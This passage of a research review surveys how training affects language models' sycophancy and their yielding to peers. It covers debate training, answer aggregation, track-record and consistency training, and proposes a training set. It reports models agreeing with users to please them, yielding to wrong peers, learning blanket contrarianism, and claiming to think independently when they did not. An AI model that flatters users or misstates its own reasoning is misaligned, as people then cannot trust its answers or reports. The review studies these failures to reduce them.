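*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that a method for reducing sycophancy can fail to separate it from factual agreement, even when the model represents the two differently. Llama-3-8B agreed that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats, depending on what the user had said. Its activations in these cases were largely distinct from its activations when it agreed with a fact, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan computed a steering direction from the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing, which mixed the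 two kinds of agreement. Steering with it cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with true statements by 14%.

Developers can't always use the information they find in a model's activations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers searched for a single direction that controls whether a model gives in, and failed to find one in either model tested. In *Silent Dissent*, researchers tried to restore agents' original answers by strengthening the fact behind them in the activations. This worked in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model, even though the fact was about as easy to detect there.

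*Silent Dissent* also shows that a model can resist a group for reasons largely unrelated to evidence. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers on only 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, but on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. Kumaran and colleagues had found the same kind of attachment to earlier answers in Gemma. A method that strengthens this attachment will make a model more resistant to its peers whether its first answer was right or wrong.

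Taken together, the evidence supports a partly shared mechanism but not an unavoidable trade-off. Even an ideal assistant would need some way for claims in a prompt to change its answer, so yielding and updating should share some parts. What matters is how strongly each claim's effect depends on the support for it, and the frontier models already gave more weight to sources that seemed reliable. Joint training and reasoning on mathematical subjects each improved both behaviours in some cases, as did the separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence in Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), *Pressure, What Pressure?*

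Models that already resist pressure well may be harder to improve. Most of the gains from joint training came from models that had yielded about half the time or more, while Qwen3-8B, which yielded least often at the start, usually got worse in at least one respect. Many of today's assistants may be more like Qwen3-8B in this way. The evidence about them is still only behavioural, because the pruning and steering experiments all used open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

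## Training models to weigh other answers

Ma et al. and Shapira et al. found that training a model to resist pressure often makes it reject good corrections too. Several other teams have tried to teach models when to accept another answer. What a model learns depends heavily on how often the peers in its training examples are right and whether the prompt contains any clue about which of them to trust.

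### Debates that reward both accepting and resisting

For the first of these methods, persuasion-balanced training, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had two small models discuss trivia questions (*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, 2024). Each model first answered without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second usually agreed with the first. At later turns, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic or emotion, or to be receptive or resistant. The conversation then continued separately from each reply, so one question produced a tree of conversations.

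A reply earned a point if its own answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later. The researchers then paired replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation, and used preference training to favour the one with more points. The higher-scoring reply resisted the other model's answer more often than it accepted it, so they dropped some of the pairs that favoured resisting to balance the two.

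For comparison, they trained copies on only one kind of pair. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended with the right answer. In half of the test conversations the other model argued against a right answer, and in the other half it offered a correction.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
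| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance nearly eliminated useful corrections. It also failed to protect the 70B model's right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. In the smaller Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 64.7% but cut the share of corrections accepted from 65.6% to 22.4%. With balanced training, Mistral kept 53.0% of its right answers and accepted 59.2% of corrections, still fewer corrections than before training.

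Balanced training also improved the results when the 70B model debated a weaker model. Before training, the 70B model lost much of its advantage if it answered first, because it was also the first to read the weaker model's answer and be influenced by it. After training, the order mattered much less, and the pair's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%.

To find out what the trained models relied on, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers. They could do so 96% of the time using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the other one. How confident the replies sounded made no reliable difference. Relying on these probabilities is an improvement on following whoever sounds surest, but a model that gives "Russia" a higher probability than "France" will still reject a correction to "France". The training conversations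 contained no record of who was usually right, so the model could not learn from them when to trust a source over its own judgment.

### Combining eight solutions

AggLM trains a model to read several solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, using sets of eight solutions that the same model had written separately. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the majority answer.

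They called a set of solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy otherwise, then trained on all the hard sets and half as many easy ones. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions of 30 problems each. The second column of figures is for solutions from a stronger model that was not used in AggLM's training.

| Method | Solutions by Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
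| One solution | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| Majority vote of eight | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B reads all eight | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| AggLM reads all eight | 46.5% | 68.9% |

AggLM improved on voting most when few of the eight solutions agreed, and was about as accurate as voting when most of them did. It could also produce a correct answer that was in none of the solutions. Training the model to solve the same problems on its own raised its accuracy only from 33.0% to 34.5%, so most of AggLM's gain came from learning to use the solutions.

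The results depended on the mix of easy and hard sets. A model trained only on hard sets averaged 41.7%, almost the same as the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely finding a right answer, which left little to reward. The model may also have learned to avoid the most common answer, which was always wrong in those sets, but they didn't test for this. Adding one easy set for every twenty hard ones raised the average to 45.7%. Using every easy set, about 2.7 for each hard one, lowered it to 43.0%, probably because the model could then earn most of the reward by copying the majority.

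AggLM was given full solutions whose steps it could check, which provide much more information than a list of votes. But full solutions can also mislead a model. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), reading candidate solutions raised accuracy by 29.0 percentage points over solving the problem afresh when at least two candidates were right, but lowered it by 12.3 points when all of them were wrong.

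### Peers with a track record

When a model can't check an answer, the source's record may be the best evidence it has. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test built around simulated quizzes. The model sees earlier rounds with the same peers, then a new question with their answers. Some peers repeat the answer the model gave when asked alone, and others contradict it with either the right answer or a wrong one. The earlier rounds vary how often the peers *agreed with the model*, which is a poor substitute for how often they were right, because a peer that shared all the model's mistakes would have a perfect record of agreement.

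The researchers compared ways of improving five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With peers present, average accuracy was 44.2% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, 48.2% with a prompt to reflect and revise, and 52.4% with a prompt to be confident and independent. The best form of reinforcement learning reached 60.7%. It included the peers and their history in the training prompts, let the model reason freely, and rewarded only right answers. Those models scored 65.6% without peers, so peers still lowered their accuracy by about five points.

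Few methods reduced this loss, which Song and colleagues express as a percentage of the model's accuracy when answering alone. Reinforcement learning with peers in the prompt and an instruction to debate the question internally reduced it by about one percentage point on average, compared with the untrained models. Including peers in training helped the larger models by about four points but hurt the 3-billion-parameter ones by about as much. Asking for reflection reduced the loss by six points in Qwen2.5-7B but increased it by up to 20 in Llama models. Training without peers, or only on questions the model was unsure of or had got wrong, tended to increase it. For the most accurate variant, the researchers report a loss close to that of the untrained models in their detailed results but a larger one in their abstract and conclusion.

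Training can improve a model even if it increases the accuracy the model loses when it sees its peers' answers. If accuracy rises from 50% to 65% alone and from 48% to 60% with peers' answers, the loss grows from 2 points to 5, but the model is right more often in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning had a clearer flaw. It raised the share of mistakes that models corrected by 7 points but lowered the share of right answers they kept by 16 points, which suggests they had mainly learned to follow their peers.

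*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed why rewarding right answers may not teach a model to use a track record. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B answers from two peers. One peer was right in all five earlier rounds and on the current question, and the other was wrong every time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems when the peers explained their reasoning. At test time, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the current question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, which means the model had mostly ignored the record and judged the current replies.

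When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, while a copy trained to solve problems alone scored 64.9%. When peers gave only their answers, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. One of the two peers had always been right in training, so the model had learned to choose between them instead of solving the problem.

Epistemic Context Learning, the researchers' remedy, splits the task in two. The model first sees only the earlier rounds, describes how reliable each peer is and names the best one. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own description, but not the earlier rounds. Training rewards the model for naming the right peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% when peers gave only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when they also gave explanations. The split was essential, because when the model did everything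 in one step, adding the reward for naming the right peer cut accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had guessed who was reliable from the current answers.

In a harder test with four peers, one was always right and three defended wrong answers with subtly faulty reasoning. When peers gave answers without reasoning, Qwen3-4B trained in this way scored 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 70.0% for a copy trained without the track records. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100% on GPQA by following the two steps with no extra training, though the test had only 40 questions.

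The method's weakness is that models can rely too much on a peer's good record. When the reliable peer was wrong and an unreliable one was right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Five rounds also give limited evidence of reliability. If half of the peers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, a peer that gets all five answers right still has about a 12% chance of being from the weaker half.

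### Answering the same with and without a cue

*Consistency training* instead teaches a model to ignore certain parts of a prompt. The simplest version records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a cue such as "I believe the answer is B", and trains the model to give its original answer. Another version trains the model's activations, rather than its words, to match those from the plain question. Neither version requires knowing the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that both reduced sycophancy in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that the simplest version did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. They also warned that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much.

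The reason lies in the training target, which is

P(answer | question, cue) = P(answer | question)

By Bayes' rule, ignoring a cue is correct only if the cue is equally likely whichever answer is right. A model should therefore learn to ignore a peer's group colour, but not the votes of well-informed sources. In the earlier example, the votes of five independent sources should lower the assistant's confidence from 80% to about 5%, but consistency training would teach it to stay at 80%.

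In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods, using suggested answers that were wrong about 80% of the time. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of right ones about as much, even when the two were compared on the same questions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, beneficial revisions fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful ones. In the eighth, harmful revisions hardly fell.

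The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of harmful revisions. Training with suggestions in several places reduced this problem, but didn't help the models tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

Using the known answers to choose better training targets didn't help either. It preserved more of the beneficial revisions but prevented fewer of the harmful ones. One likely reason is that right and wrong suggestions had the same wording and no information about their source, so the model couldn't tell them apart on questions it couldn't answer itself. Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone testing consistency training include right suggestions and place suggestions in new positions, since tests with only wrong suggestions in the usual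 place would miss both problems.

### Why peers that are always wrong teach contrarianism

If the peers in every training example give the wrong answer, a model can get every yes/no question right by choosing the opposite answer, without reading the question. With four options, ruling out the peers' answer raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 25% to 33%. In the odds calculation, a source that is never right has a likelihood ratio of zero, so its support should reduce the odds of any answer to zero. A model that learned this rule perfectly would abandon "France" if its peers also answered "France".

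If the peers' answers in the training set are always wrong, the model never loses marks for rejecting them. On questions the model already gets right, a stubborn model, which keeps its own answer, scores as well as a contrarian one, which avoids its peers' answer. But on questions where the model would have made the same mistake as its peers, the stubborn model is wrong while the contrarian one has a chance of being right, so including these questions makes training favour contrarianism.

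*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on two-option questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose X". One version of the training used only wrong majorities, while the main version used majorities that were right half the time. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same after the claim was added.

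| Majorities in training | Unchanged when the majority was wrong | Unchanged when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The model trained on wrong majorities would rank first on an Asch-style test, but when the majority was right, it changed its answer nearly three times as often as the mixed model. Some of those changes could have been corrections, but Wang and colleagues report that its performance got worse when the majority was right and conclude that it had learned to reject the majority's answer.

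The mixed version improved accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% with wrong majorities and from 83.8% to 91.9% with right ones. Part of this gain was general, since accuracy without any claim also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%. But a majority that is right half the time on a two-option question gives no information about the answer, so the best policy in training was to ignore it. This teaches a model to resist worthless claims without teaching it to use good ones. A model that had learned to ignore majorities would waste the evidence from a panel such as Kohli's nine judges, which were usually right when they all agreed.

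A majority that is right half the time is uninformative only when there are two options. If a developer used the same 50% figure to train a model on four-option questions, the peers' answers would usually be informative, because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

### Teaching a model to use stated accuracy

To learn to weigh a source, a model needs training examples in which the best response depends on how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung built puzzles for this purpose in *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026). Clues of known reliability pointed to one of two answers and determined how sure the model should be. A source then gave the other answer and stated how often it was right. As with Kumaran and colleagues' ideal observer, the model should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence.

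They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of examples that rewarded either resisting pressure or accepting testimony, regardless of the source's reliability. As they gave more weight to the examples that rewarded acceptance, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97% of the time. But its rate of rejecting a source no better than a coin toss also fell, from 85% to zero. Persuasion-balanced training could avoid this problem on trivia questions because the models knew something about the answers themselves. Here the two sources' messages differed only in their stated accuracy.

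Yang and Yeung then used preference training on examples in which the source's accuracy determined the better response. The share of correct decisions rose from 64% in the untrained model to 84%. As the clues raised the certainty of the model's own answer from 60% to 90%, the source accuracy it required before switching rose from about 75% to about 89%. The trained model therefore compared the source's accuracy with its own confidence, but was somewhat too reluctant to switch when it was unsure.

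Training the model to imitate the correct responses to the same examples failed, and only 50% of its decisions were correct. Imitation training also did badly in KAIROS, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment it taught models to say they were thinking independently without doing so. In a sample of 50 replies, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge of the subject.

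The model trained on stated accuracy had weaknesses too. Its training examples gave accuracy as decimals, and it could also use percentages, but not phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". When an independent audit contradicted a source's claimed accuracy, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training, so a source could mislead it by exaggerating its own record.

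### A possible training set

These results suggest the following sketch of what a better training set might contain. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Type of example | What varies | What to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, accuracy stated | How accurate the peers are, how many there are, and whether they copied | Confidence close to what Bayes' rule gives |
| Factual, accuracy hidden | The peers' past answers, including good peers who slip and groups that are all wrong | The right answer, with confidence that matches how often the model is right |
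| Factual, with reasons | Sound and faulty reasons, similar in length and tone | The right answer, and finding the faulty step |
| Irrelevant details | Group colours, the order of the answers, their place in the prompt | The same answer each time |
| Value-laden | Which side has the majority, and who was polled | Using the poll only for the questions it can answer |
| Arbitrary | Whether the user needs a match, a difference or neither | Meeting that need |

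In the first type, the same question should appear several times with only one detail changed. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes/no question and one peer disagrees. The model's confidence should stay at 80% if the peer is right 50% of the time, fall to 63% if the peer is right 70% of the time, and fall to 31% if the peer is right 90% of the time. The model should change its answer only in the 90% case. If that peer agrees instead, the model's confidence should rise to 97%. Training needs to include examples of agreement because a contrarian model loses marks on them.

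The stated accuracy figures have to be true over the whole training set. Peers described as 70% accurate should be right on 70% of the questions, and on 70% of those the model finds hard, or the model will learn to distrust the figures. To address the weakness that Yang and Yeung found, some examples should include a source that exaggerates its accuracy and an independent record that shows its actual accuracy.

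When the prompt contains no information about the peers, the model will probably rely on how often such peers were right in training. Invented answers could make that default badly wrong, so training examples without this information should use real answers from current models. Real answers also contain realistic patterns of shared mistakes. Right and wrong majorities both need to be common enough that the model can't get most of the reward by always following the majority or always going against it.

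Labels should not all be swapped at random. A group's colour should never predict who is right, so consistency training would suit it well. But if the label "expert" is equally uninformative in training, the model may learn to ignore real experts. It would be better to make experts more accurate on average in the training data but include some with poor records, so that the model learns to give the record more weight than the title.

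When an example involves values, the reward should depend on how the model uses the poll, not on which side it takes. The phone-ban test described earlier could supply such examples, and consistency training could teach the model to keep its verdict on fairness when the majority flips. If the prompt also gives the parents' reasons, the verdict should be allowed to change, but then someone has to judge which reasons are good. Developers would need graders with different political views to do this, or the training could teach the model the graders' opinions.

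Arbitrary examples are easier to score, because the developer decides in advance whether the user needs the model's answer to match the others or differ from them. If the user needs neither, matching and differing should earn the same reward, so that the model doesn't learn to favor either.

Reinforcement learning or preference training would probably work better than imitation for most of these examples. The developer should reserve some labels, phrasings and positions only for testing, because the trained models described above often failed when such details changed. The test should include both good and bad groups of peers, as in the earlier comparison of stubborn, discerning and following models.
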